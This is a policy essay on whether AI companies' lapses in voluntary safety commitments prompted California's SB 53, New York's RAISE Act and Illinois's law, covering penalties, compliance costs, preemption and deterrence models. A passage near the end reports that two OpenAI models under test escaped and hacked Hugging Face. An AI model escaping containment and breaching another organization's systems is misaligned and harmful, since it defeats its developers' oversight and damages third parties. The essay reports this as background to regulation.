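Wiener and the New York sponsors mentioned the danger of catastrophe more consistently than anything else. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener quoted the working group's conclusion that evidence had grown, even since its March draft, for the risk that models would help novices make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and for the risk of losing control of a model. His statement to the Assembly committee also relied on the working group's report. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores cited warnings of biological attacks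 and loss of control in the State Senate's announcement of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), where Bores described the law as "New York seeing around the corner".

Some of the evidence of danger came from the companies' own safety reports. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took two examples from the working group. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. The committee quoted the card without mentioning that Google had published it late. It used the card to show why developers should have to disclose their capability thresholds, and Wiener agreed to amend the bill accordingly. The companies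 therefore gave lawmakers a reason to legislate by reporting what their models could do, as they had promised.

Senator Scott Wiener's other main reason for the law was competition. The July release cited the need for a "level playing field", and his office repeated this in September. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. This reason implies that some companies do less than others, but not that any broke a promise. A company that never made a promise can undercut one that did, and a law would level the field between them just as well.

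Lawmakers also wanted to prevent future lapses. In a passage on whistleblowers, the working group noted that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy might not violate any existing law, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. The group presented this as a gap in the law and did not claim that it had happened. The Assembly committee compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and argued that accountability should not have to wait for a catastrophe. Gounardes wanted to ensure that no company had an incentive to "cut corners", according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* (2025). TechRepublic also reports that Bores told CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law".

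A lawmaker who distrusts promises because nobody can enforce them will want a law whether or not anyone has broken a promise, so it is easy to mistake a preventive law for a punishment.

There is much less evidence that lawmakers meant to respond to past lapses. Wiener's July release lists the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and credits several Californian developers with "industry-leading safety practices". Wiener did not justify the bill in that release or the September one by accusing a company of breaking its word. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, made the bill sound even less like a penalty when it wrote to the legislature that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

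The findings at the start of California's act are the closest its lawmakers came to naming a lapse. The July draft noted, without criticism, that developers had already committed to creating safety protocols and releasing risk assessment results. Lawmakers then rewrote that finding. In the enacted version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), they credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

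That is a complaint about how companies behaved, and the conduct of Google and xAI earlier in the year would fit it. But the finding does not identify a company or a broken promise. Reports could also be inconsistent even if every company had kept its word, because the companies had never agreed on a common format. In July, the Assembly committee had complained that model cards vary widely in detail.

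Lawmakers also changed developers' duties between July and September. The July draft required developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" their protocols, and the final act added a duty to comply with what they publish. If worry about broken promises influenced any part of the text, it was probably this added duty. But the committee's September analysis does not link the change to any lapse, and a wish to prevent future lapses would explain it equally well.

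The clear exception is Bores, whose article argued for the RAISE Act because the leading companies had not kept their commitments. Bores was not asking the state to punish anyone, but his argument still fits premise 2, which requires only that breaches led to the law. He made it while the bill was on Governor Hochul's desk, so the article may have influenced the governor's decision but not the legislature's vote in June. The sponsors did not repeat the charge when they announced the signing. Gounardes accused "Big tech oligarchs" of putting profits ahead of safety, which a company can do without breaking a promise.

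Politicians' public statements are imperfect evidence of why they act. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed the previous bill, so he had good reason to present SB 53 as a modest measure that responsible companies could accept, and accusing Google of bad faith would not have helped. The lapses may also have influenced the law indirectly. SB 53's listed supporters include the Midas Project and AI Lab Watch, two small watchdogs that track whether AI companies keep their safety promises. They were two of several dozen supporters, but lapses could plausibly have made such groups push harder and given legislators' staff something to cite in private.

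### Promises as a ready-made draft

Another explanation for the resemblance between the promises and the laws is that lawmakers who wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe needed a text, and the companies had already written most of one. Under this reading, the promises determined what the laws contained, but whether companies had kept them mattered little.

If broken promises caused the laws, lawmakers would have concentrated on the promises that companies broke. Companies scored poorly on protecting model weights in Wang and colleagues' assessment, yet SB 53 treats that subject no more strictly than the nine others that a developer's safety framework must cover. If the promises instead served as a draft for the laws, lawmakers would have copied both kept and broken promises and left out whatever the industry had refused to accept, which is closer to what happened. SB 1047 and the RAISE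 Act as first passed both banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the ban did not survive in California or New York.

Existing promises also made a law easier to pass. A company that has publicly promised to publish a safety framework would find it awkward to claim that publishing one is too burdensome. Sponsors accused of stifling innovation could point, as the Secure AI Project did, to what the largest companies said they were already doing. Wiener had fewer examples to point to in early 2024, when only a few companies had published frameworks.

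New York's final text is the clearest case of copying. When the New York State Senate replaced the original RAISE Act in 2026, it copied California's findings almost word for word, including the statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The copied findings are poor evidence that New York's lawmakers had looked at the companies' conduct and reacted to it, though the lawmakers presumably agreed with them.

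The view that the promises served as a draft for the laws does not explain the penalties. The companies had never offered to pay a penalty for ignoring their own frameworks, so lawmakers added that part themselves. Doubt about whether companies would keep their promises must have played some role. Actual lapses would have been a reasonable ground for that doubt but not a necessary one, since SB 1047 had proposed far heavier penalties before those lapses occurred.

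### If every promise had been kept

Wiener would almost certainly still have introduced SB 53 if every Seoul signer had published its framework by February 2025, xAI had met its deadline, and Google had released its model card on the same day as the model. Senate committees already had the bill in March 2025, before two of these three lapses were complete, and Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models for more than a year.

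Wiener would probably also have added the framework duties in July even if companies had kept all their promises. The duties followed from the working group's report, which existed because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and promised something better. With perfect compliance, the group would have had more disclosures to quote and would still have had its main evidence, the growing capabilities of the models.

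The July amendments also had a cause unrelated to the companies' promises. Congress had been considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which could have blocked SB 53 regardless of how the companies behaved. At the start of July, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, and Wiener presented the amendments as building on that vote.

Whether the bill would still have become law is less certain. If developers had kept their promises, opponents could have argued that voluntary commitments were working and that a statute was unnecessary. Legislators would have found it harder to write that some developers' reporting was insufficient, and they might have settled for a duty to publish without a duty to comply. But the Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7, so there is little reason to think that the lapses decided the vote. Newsom had to change his mind, and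 none of his known reasons for doing so depends on a broken promise. His stated objections to SB 1047 concerned its design, and SB 53 answered some of them by replacing most of the earlier bill's demands with disclosure. SB 53 still selected models by computing power, so politics also contributed to his change of position.

The lapses therefore probably made SB 53 somewhat easier to justify and may have affected its wording, but a similar law would very likely have passed without them. They could have mattered more in New York, where Bores used them to urge Governor Hochul to sign. But the legislature had already passed the bill, and Hochul's negotiations produced a law modeled on California's. Timing is weaker evidence against their influence in Illinois, where lawmakers acted in 2026 and had another year of the companies' conduct to consider, though they also had two finished statutes to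 copy.

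## Whether codification is a penalty, and who bears its cost

Whatever caused the state laws, they can work as a penalty only if they burden developers, which is premise 3 of the argument. Codification does burden them, and it burdens companies that are not keeping their promises more than companies that are, although it is not a punishment in the sense legal philosophers usually use. But the burden appears to be small for the largest developers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and less than a year after the governor signed it, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it.

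### Hart's definition of punishment

The best-known definition of punishment comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, describes it as arguably the classical definition. For Hart, a standard case of punishment meets five conditions:

- It involves pain or something else that people normally consider unpleasant.
- It is a response to an offense against legal rules.
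- It falls on the offender, or on someone the authorities believe to be the offender.
- Someone other than the offender imposes it intentionally.
- Whoever imposes it has authority under the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

Codification does not respond to a legal offense, because no statute required companies to keep their voluntary commitments and breaking one was not an offense in itself. Codification also binds companies that broke no promises. SB 53 applies to every large frontier developer, including those that kept all their promises, those that never made any and those that do not exist yet.

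The condition about authority is only partly met. California's legislature can impose duties on companies that operate there, but the companies made their promises to the White House and to foreign governments, not to California.

Lawmakers passed the laws intentionally, but a punishment is usually also intended to be burdensome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) uses that intention to distinguish punishment from other impositions, such as taxes. California's lawmakers seem to have seen the burden as a side effect, and they tried to limit it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the aim of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. A company can contribute to that aim even if compliance costs it almost nothing.

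The Encyclopedia also distinguishes punishments, which express condemnation, from penalties, such as parking tickets, which may not. "Penalty" is therefore the better word for laws that do not accuse any particular company. Even so, a parking ticket goes only to the driver who parked illegally, while these laws would also bind companies that kept their promises.

Hart meant the definition to cover only standard cases, and a looser one would fit codification better. In *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, Brown Coverdale and Wringe defend a broad view that includes punishments by schools and punishments of business corporations. They also argue that the test is whether the recipient experiences the treatment as burdensome, whatever the punisher intended. On this view, a broken promise could count as the wrongdoing, and lawmakers' wish for a light burden would not matter.

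Companies that broke no promises are still a problem for the view that codification is a penalty. Thomsen imagines a soldier who sneaks out of a training course to eat at a diner, and an instructor who responds by halving the rations of everyone else in the squad. Thomsen suspects that many people have no firm intuition about whether this punishes the squad. One reason to think it does is that the squad may have been responsible for stopping the soldier. That reason does not apply to AI developers, because they never took responsibility for one another's promises.

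The definition does not settle whether codification can deter anyone. Hart warned against the "definitional stop", the attempt to end a substantive argument by appealing to the meaning of a word. A tax on cigarettes is not a punishment, but it can reduce smoking. Premise 3 therefore requires only that the laws burden developers.

### Paperwork, fines and lost freedom

The most visible burden on companies is writing frameworks, transparency reports and regular summaries for the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that companies must also let employees report dangers anonymously and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Companies will have to pay for an auditor in Illinois and a share of the state's administrative costs in New York.

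AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* examines a narrower set of paperwork, the reports that a proposed federal rule would have required AI developers to submit to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The official estimate was 333 hours of work. AEI considers official estimates too low and asked three language models for their own, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year.

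The 1,140-hour figure is a language model's guess, which is weak evidence, and SB 53 requires different documents. But 1,140 hours is only about seven months of work for one full-time employee. If complying with SB 53 took ten times as long, it would occupy about six full-time employees for a year, at a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

The second cost is exposure to fines, since even a company that intends to comply may make a mistake or disagree with the Attorney General about what a vague promise meant. But California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, or about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest such company. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet each have annual revenue above $100 billion, so each takes in $1 million in less than six minutes.

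The committee records that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million when they cut the maximum penalty to a tenth of the original figure. Together, these changes lowered the maximum from 10% of the smallest covered company's revenue to 0.2%. The fine alone is unlikely to worry a large developer much, though a company could owe several penalties at once, and a lawsuit would also bring legal fees and bad publicity.

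Once its promise becomes law, a company also loses the freedom to break it quietly and risk only embarrassment. That freedom was worth more if the promise was expensive to keep.

Keeping a safety promise can be very expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI said that strengthening security while it trains and evaluates models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company also said that the safeguards used a meaningful amount of computing power. It did not attribute these costs to SB 53, but they suggest that keeping a safety promise costs much more than documenting it.

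### Why the cost is uneven

Suppose two developers, A and B, have both promised in their frameworks to run tests costing $20 million a year, but only A runs them. A new law then requires both to follow their frameworks, and the paperwork costs each $1 million a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the law's cost to each company depends on what it does next.

| After the law takes effect | Extra cost per year |
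|---|---|
| A keeps running the tests | $1 million |
| B starts running the tests | $21 million |
| B publicly removes the promise | $1 million, plus any criticism |
| B keeps skipping the tests | $1 million, plus any fines |

If B starts running the tests, the law costs it 21 times as much as it costs A. Both companies then spend $21 million a year, so B loses the saving it made by breaking its promise. A may even come out ahead, because its rival has lost a $20 million advantage. The phrase "industry-wide cost" obscures this difference, since every company pays for the paperwork but only companies that were not already doing what they promised must also pay to start doing it.

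This works only if B complies, and B has cheaper options. It could remove the promise and explain why, or keep skipping the tests and risk a fine. The three states could together seek $10 million for skipping a test and lying about it, but that is only half of what the tests cost in this example. The law would be more likely to change B's conduct if the tests were cheap.

The extra cost also depends on how a company behaves after the law takes effect, not before. For example, xAI's delay in publishing its framework did not add to its duties when SB 53 took effect. A company that broke a promise for two years and then complied would pay the same from then on as one that had always complied, and it would keep the money it had saved by breaking the promise. Codification therefore does very little to penalize past lapses and mainly burdens companies whose lapses would otherwise have continued.

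Some companies can face the larger cost without having broken a promise. A developer that had never made a promise or run any tests would also have to start from nothing, although it could write a modest framework. A careful developer also risks more fines if it writes a detailed framework than if it writes a vague one. Yet a company that breaks its commitment on identifying AI-generated images owes nothing under SB 53 for doing so.

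### Support from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's position in 2025 resembled developer A's. It already did most of what SB 53 would require, and it wanted its rivals held to the same standard. When it endorsed the bill on September 8, it listed the monetary penalties among the things the bill would achieve. It also wanted California to go further by requiring more detail about tests and safeguards and by letting regulators update the rules. A company that saw the bill as a punishment would be unlikely to ask for this.

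Anthropic's support had limits. It preferred federal regulation and criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It endorsed SB 53 three days after the bill's last amendment, when lawmakers had already weakened it. The endorsement is good evidence that SB 53 was not a serious burden for Anthropic, but not that Anthropic would have welcomed every safety law.

OpenAI changed its position more. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about the safety rules California was considering. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, so the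 proposal would have left the company with few additional duties to California.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI actively opposed SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it, while Brookings wrote that OpenAI had not opposed it. The Assembly committee's September summary listed several trade associations as opponents, but not OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says more narrowly that OpenAI did not support the bill until after Newsom had signed it.

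On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to add to its AI safety law, SB 53. A month earlier, two models OpenAI was testing had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request for developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

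In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one that would mandate independent risk assessments, according to Forkast.

### Why a developer might want regulation

A company may support a law because it will burden competitors. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a regulatory "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 letter that larger companies could bear compliance costs more easily.

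But SB 53 spares start-ups with little revenue from its main duties, so it does little to keep them out unless California extends those duties to them. This explanation is stronger for large rivals. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. A developer that has decided to spend money on safety has a commercial reason to want everyone else to do the same.

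OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid stricter rules. Lehane said in a May 2026 interview that the question in California, New York and Illinois had always been "what kind" of regulation would happen, not whether it would. Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* for Politico, writes that the laws OpenAI favored have "relatively few regulatory teeth" and create little new liability for catastrophic harm. Bordelon also reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input into the California and New York laws. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

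On this explanation, whether a law is a burden depends on the alternative. SB 53 burdens OpenAI more than having no law would, but much less than SB 1047 would have. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 left out.

But OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois bill, which included both of these requirements. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI over state laws, told Politico the endorsement was a pleasant surprise. So avoiding stricter rules cannot be the company's only motive, unless it expected something harsher than audits.

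Lehane's own explanation is a strategy called "reverse federalism". OpenAI wants large states to pass matching laws, which would create a national standard in practice while Congress remains deadlocked, and wants Congress to adopt that standard eventually. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's proposed federal framework would codify the state laws and then preempt (displace) them.

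A single standard would spare developers from following many different ones. OpenAI (2025) warned that state legislatures were considering about 1,000 AI bills and that a "patchwork" of rules could slow innovation without improving safety. If the realistic alternative was dozens of conflicting laws, three similar laws could reduce OpenAI's costs. Bordelon adds that Lehane modeled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations.

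This strategy explains OpenAI's support for the New York and Illinois laws better than it explains the August request. In July 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) urged states to agree on safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits, and warned that further additions risked "policy creep". Five weeks later, OpenAI asked California to add to its law. If California had agreed, its law would no longer have matched the other two until New York and Illinois copied the change.

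The timing fits a change in OpenAI's view of the risk, since it had just seen its own models attack another company. The Next Web reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. No state law required these costly steps. But because OpenAI was already paying for better monitoring, it also had more reason to want its rivals to pay for it. We therefore cannot tell from the August request which motive mattered more, and Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that both explanations could be true.

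OpenAI's conduct if California refused its request would be better evidence. A company that had become convinced of the danger would presumably monitor its models during training anyway. When OpenAI made the request, it had not said whether it would do so.

Critics were divided on the request. Calvin found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter of SB 53, given how it had behaved while the bill was pending. He also thought "reverse federalism" sounded like ordinary federalism. But he welcomed the substance, because many policymakers still did not realize that a model could be dangerous before release. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down.

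Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, argued that AI companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while "fighting commonsense guardrails". Less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

That earlier campaign is some of the best evidence that developers fear legislation. Bordelon describes nearly a year of pressure on Congress to block state AI laws, and millions of dollars that industry-funded political committees put into state races. Companies would be unlikely to go to such lengths over a few documents and a $1 million fine. They were more likely responding to the hundreds of other bills that states might pass, some of which could create serious liability. The prospect of an unpredictable law may be a considerable burden for a large developer, even though SB 53 itself is a small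 one.

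## Whether a slow, shared cost can deter one company

Premise 4 holds before any law exists only if a developer expects its own breach to hurt it more, through a later law, than the breach benefits it now. The main weakness of this threat is that a single company's breach usually does little to change whether a law passes. The delay before a law takes effect is a smaller problem.

### When the threat of a law outweighs a breach

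The threat of a law gives a company a reason to keep a promise only if

g < d × C / (1 + r)^T

where:

- g is what the company gains from the breach, such as the time and money it saves by skipping a test
- d is the marginal effect of the breach, meaning how much it raises the probability that a law passes
- C is what the law would cost this company, including any conduct it would rather have avoided
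- r is the company's yearly discount rate, which measures how much less it values a dollar next year than a dollar today
- T is the number of years until the law takes effect.

Only the increase in the probability of a law can deter the company, because it faces the rest of the risk either way. If a law has a 60% chance of passing when the company keeps its promise and a 65% chance when it doesn't, d is 0.05.

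Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cost a company $50 million and take effect in two years. Breaking a promise would make the law five percentage points more likely, and the company discounts future costs at 20% a year. The expected cost of breaking the promise is 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, which discounting reduces to about $1.7 million. The threat of the law gives the company a reason to keep the promise only if keeping it costs less than that.

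Now suppose the industry has six such companies. The law would burden all of them, so the breach costs the industry about $10.4 million. If the breach is worth $5 million to the company that commits it, that company nets about $3.3 million, while its five rivals together lose about $8.7 million. A company that considers only its own profits would therefore break the promise, even though a single owner of all six would keep it.

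Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Largest gain the threat can outweigh |
|---|---|
| None | $1.7 million |
| The law takes effect immediately | $2.5 million |
| The company discounts at 100% a year | $0.6 million |
| The law costs the company twice as much | $3.5 million |
| Congress has a 50% chance of displacing the law before it takes effect | $0.9 million |
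| The breach makes the law 20 points more likely | $6.9 million |

Of these changes, only the last is enough to prevent the $5 million breach. Raising the cost of the law would also work, but it would have to reach $144 million. If a company would welcome the law, as Anthropic welcomed SB 53, C is zero or negative and the threat gives the company no reason to keep its promises.

### How long the laws took

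The table below shows the number of months from the first White House commitments (July 2023) and the Seoul commitments (May 2024) to the date each state's framework duties took or will take effect. The amounts in parentheses show what a dollar of cost on that date was worth to a company when it made the promise, at a 20% discount rate.

| Framework duties in force | After the White House commitments | After the Seoul commitments |
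|---|---|---|
| California, January 2026 | 29 months (64 cents) | 19 months (75 cents) |
| New York, January 2027 | 41 months (54 cents) | 31 months (62 cents) |
| Illinois, January 2028 | 53 months (45 cents) | 43 months (52 cents) |

These delays are long, but a company deciding whether to break a promise should measure the delay from the breach. The lapses that are easiest to date came much later than the promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card about nine months before SB 53 took effect, and xAI missed its own deadline for a framework less than eight months before the law took effect. At a 20% discount rate, a nine-month delay reduces the present value of a law's cost by only 13%.

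Deterrence, though, depends on the delay a company expects. In March 2025, six months after the veto of SB 1047, nobody could have known that California's framework duties would take effect the following January. A developer could reasonably have expected a law to take several years or never come.

Some developers may also discount the future at rates far above 20%. If a company believes that the next year will decide which developers lead the industry, it may care little about what a law would cost it two years later. At a rate of 100%, each dollar of cost delayed by 29 months would count as only 19 cents today. Millock and Salanié (2000), in *Collective Environmental Agreements*, modeled voluntary agreements between a government and a group of polluting firms, and concluded that free-riding seriously undermines such agreements when firms are short-sighted. A firm free-rides when it leaves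 others to bear the cost of avoiding a law but still benefits from the law's absence. In their model, uncertainty about what the government will do makes the problem worse.

### Whether a state law would last

AI developers have faced a lot of that uncertainty. Even after a state passes a law, Congress can override it with a national one (federal preemption). A company that expects this has less reason to worry about the state law, unless the national law would be just as burdensome.

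After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, President Trump tried to discourage the laws without Congress. The executive order of December 11, 2025, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and instructed several agencies to act against state laws in the meantime:

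- The Attorney General was to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
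- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

In the final order, Trump criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. An earlier draft also criticized SB 53, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. But the final order's instructions were still broad enough to threaten the frontier safety laws. The Commerce Department was supposed to list laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information, and an opponent of SB 53 could try to argue that its publication duties do this. In February 2026, two members of Congress asked the department to add New York's RAISE Act to the list, S&P Global reported.

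The agencies moved slowly. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department had met its deadline by June 2026; it set up the task force on January 9. The Commerce Department had not published its list, which also delayed the Federal Communications Commission, whose 90-day deadline runs from the list's publication.

On April 24 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. This appears to have been the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. No court ruled on the original law. Colorado replaced it in May with a milder one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President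 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A developer can benefit as much from a lawsuit that leads a state to weaken its law as from one that succeeds in court.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, other states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. At the end of November 2026, the administration's efforts still consisted of the order, recommendations to Congress and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

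Congress does have that authority, and the leading proposal would use it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, making their requirements national. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but still harmful overall because it displaced so much state law, and in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he proposed fixing it.

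The two representatives and four colleagues introduced part of this plan as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets of this ban.

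But the bill would replace the state duties with heavier ones. Large developers would still have to publish a framework and follow it, and a federal official would set minimum requirements for its contents. They would also need an annual audit. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, which none of the state laws requires.

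On November 19, Trahan's office announced a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lawyers call this a floor because states can exceed the national standard but not fall below it. The office had not yet released the full text. Democrats will control the House from January.

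Preemption could therefore weaken or strengthen the threat to developers. The White House's proposals gave them reason to expect that state laws would not last. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that had counted on Congress to free it from SB 53 would instead face higher fines.

### Certainty, severity and speed

Halving the probability of a law has the same effect in the formula as halving its cost, but research on crime suggests that people do not treat the two alike. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence for deterrence is much more consistent for the certainty of punishment, especially the certainty of being caught, than for its severity. The evidence on the speed of punishment is thinner and more mixed.

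Most of that research concerns individuals, many of whom act impulsively or know little about the penalties they face. A company with lawyers and financial planners may come closer to making the calculation in the formula. Still, if managers resemble other people at all, a severe law is a poor deterrent when a breach makes its passage only slightly more likely. Lawmakers can make such a law more severe much more easily than they can make its passage depend on one company's conduct.

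### Why one firm can leave the work to another

Economists have studied threats against whole industries mostly in pollution control, where a government may ask an industry to cut emissions voluntarily or face regulation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) begins with an example of two identical firms. Without regulation, each emits 10 units of pollution and earns a profit of $100. Cutting emissions reduces a firm's profit by the square of the cut, so cutting two units costs $4 and cutting four costs $16.

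The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms do not make this cut voluntarily, it will tax both of them $4 per unit. Each firm would then cut its emissions to 8 units, since any further cut would cost more than it saved in tax. It would earn $96, pay $32 in tax and keep $64.

If both firms participate in the voluntary program, each cuts two units, pays no tax and keeps $96. If only one participates, it has to cut all four units and keeps $84, while the other cuts none and keeps $100. The table lists firm 1's profit first.

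| | Firm 2 participates | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 participates** | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| **Firm 1 does not** | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If firm 1 expects firm 2 to join, it keeps $96 by joining or $100 by staying out, so it stays out. If it expects firm 2 to stay out, it keeps $84 by making all the cuts itself or $64 by letting the tax take effect, so it makes the cuts. Firm 2 faces the same choice. The only stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, are therefore those in which exactly one firm joins, because neither firm can then do better by changing only its own decision.

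The threat works in that the two firms together meet the target and the regulator never has to impose the tax. But one of them pollutes as much as before and earns more than the firm that cooperates. Both would rather be the free-rider, and the example doesn't determine which one will be.

A tougher target makes cooperation less certain. If the regulator wanted total emissions of 12 units, a firm acting alone would have to cut eight units and would keep only $36, the same as under the tax needed to reach that target. It would have no reason to prefer cutting emissions to paying the tax, so there would also be a third equilibrium in which neither firm participates. Dawson and Segerson extend the model to any number of identical firms and conclude that some will have an incentive to participate despite the free-riding.

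This example fits AI developers only in part. One factory can offset another's emissions, but nothing Anthropic does can make up for a test that xAI skips on its own model. The comparison works better if lawmakers judge the industry as a whole. A legislator who saw most leading developers publishing frameworks and testing their models might decide no law was needed, even if one or two companies did neither. Those companies would then benefit from the good behavior of the rest.

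### If one breach is enough to bring the law

Lawmakers could apply a stricter rule, under which they legislate as soon as any company breaks its promise. Suppose the regulator in the two-firm example did this and imposed the tax on both firms if either refused to participate. With the same profits as before, the table becomes:

| | Firm 2 participates | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 participates** | $96, $96 | $64, $64 |
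| **Firm 1 does not** | $64, $64 | $64, $64 |

Free-riding is no longer profitable, because if firm 1 expects firm 2 to participate, it loses $32 by staying out. If it expects firm 2 to stay out, it keeps $64 whether or not it participates. It is now stable for every firm to participate, but also for every firm to refuse.

With more companies, too, each company's conduct affects whether the law passes only if all the others comply, because otherwise the law is coming anyway. So d equals the probability that every other company will keep its promises. In an industry of six, if a company thinks each of its five rivals is 90% likely to comply and that they decide independently, d is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In the earlier example, the threat would then outweigh a gain of up to about $20 million. If the company thinks each rival is only 50% likely to comply, d falls to about 3% and the threat outweighs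 a gain of only up to $1.1 million.

The rule therefore works only while companies trust each other to comply, and it is fragile in a large group. Sixteen organizations originally signed the Seoul commitments. If each of the other fifteen were independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all of them would comply is about 21%.

Once one company breaks its promise, d falls to zero for everyone else. Several Seoul signers had published no framework when the February 2025 deadline passed. If lawmakers had followed the single-breach rule and counted those missing frameworks as breaches, this threat would no longer have deterred a company considering a breach in March. The threat can deter companies after a first breach only if further breaches make the law more likely, earlier or harsher. A law that becomes gradually more likely as breaches accumulate is probably closer to how legislatures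 behave, but each breach then has only a small effect.

### Why a likelier law does not always deter more

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled voluntary agreements that firms enter because of a legislative threat. A single firm generally agreed to cut more pollution when legislation was more likely to follow a failure to agree. If legislation was likely enough, the firm might cut as much as would be best for society. With several firms, free-riding could make an agreement less likely.

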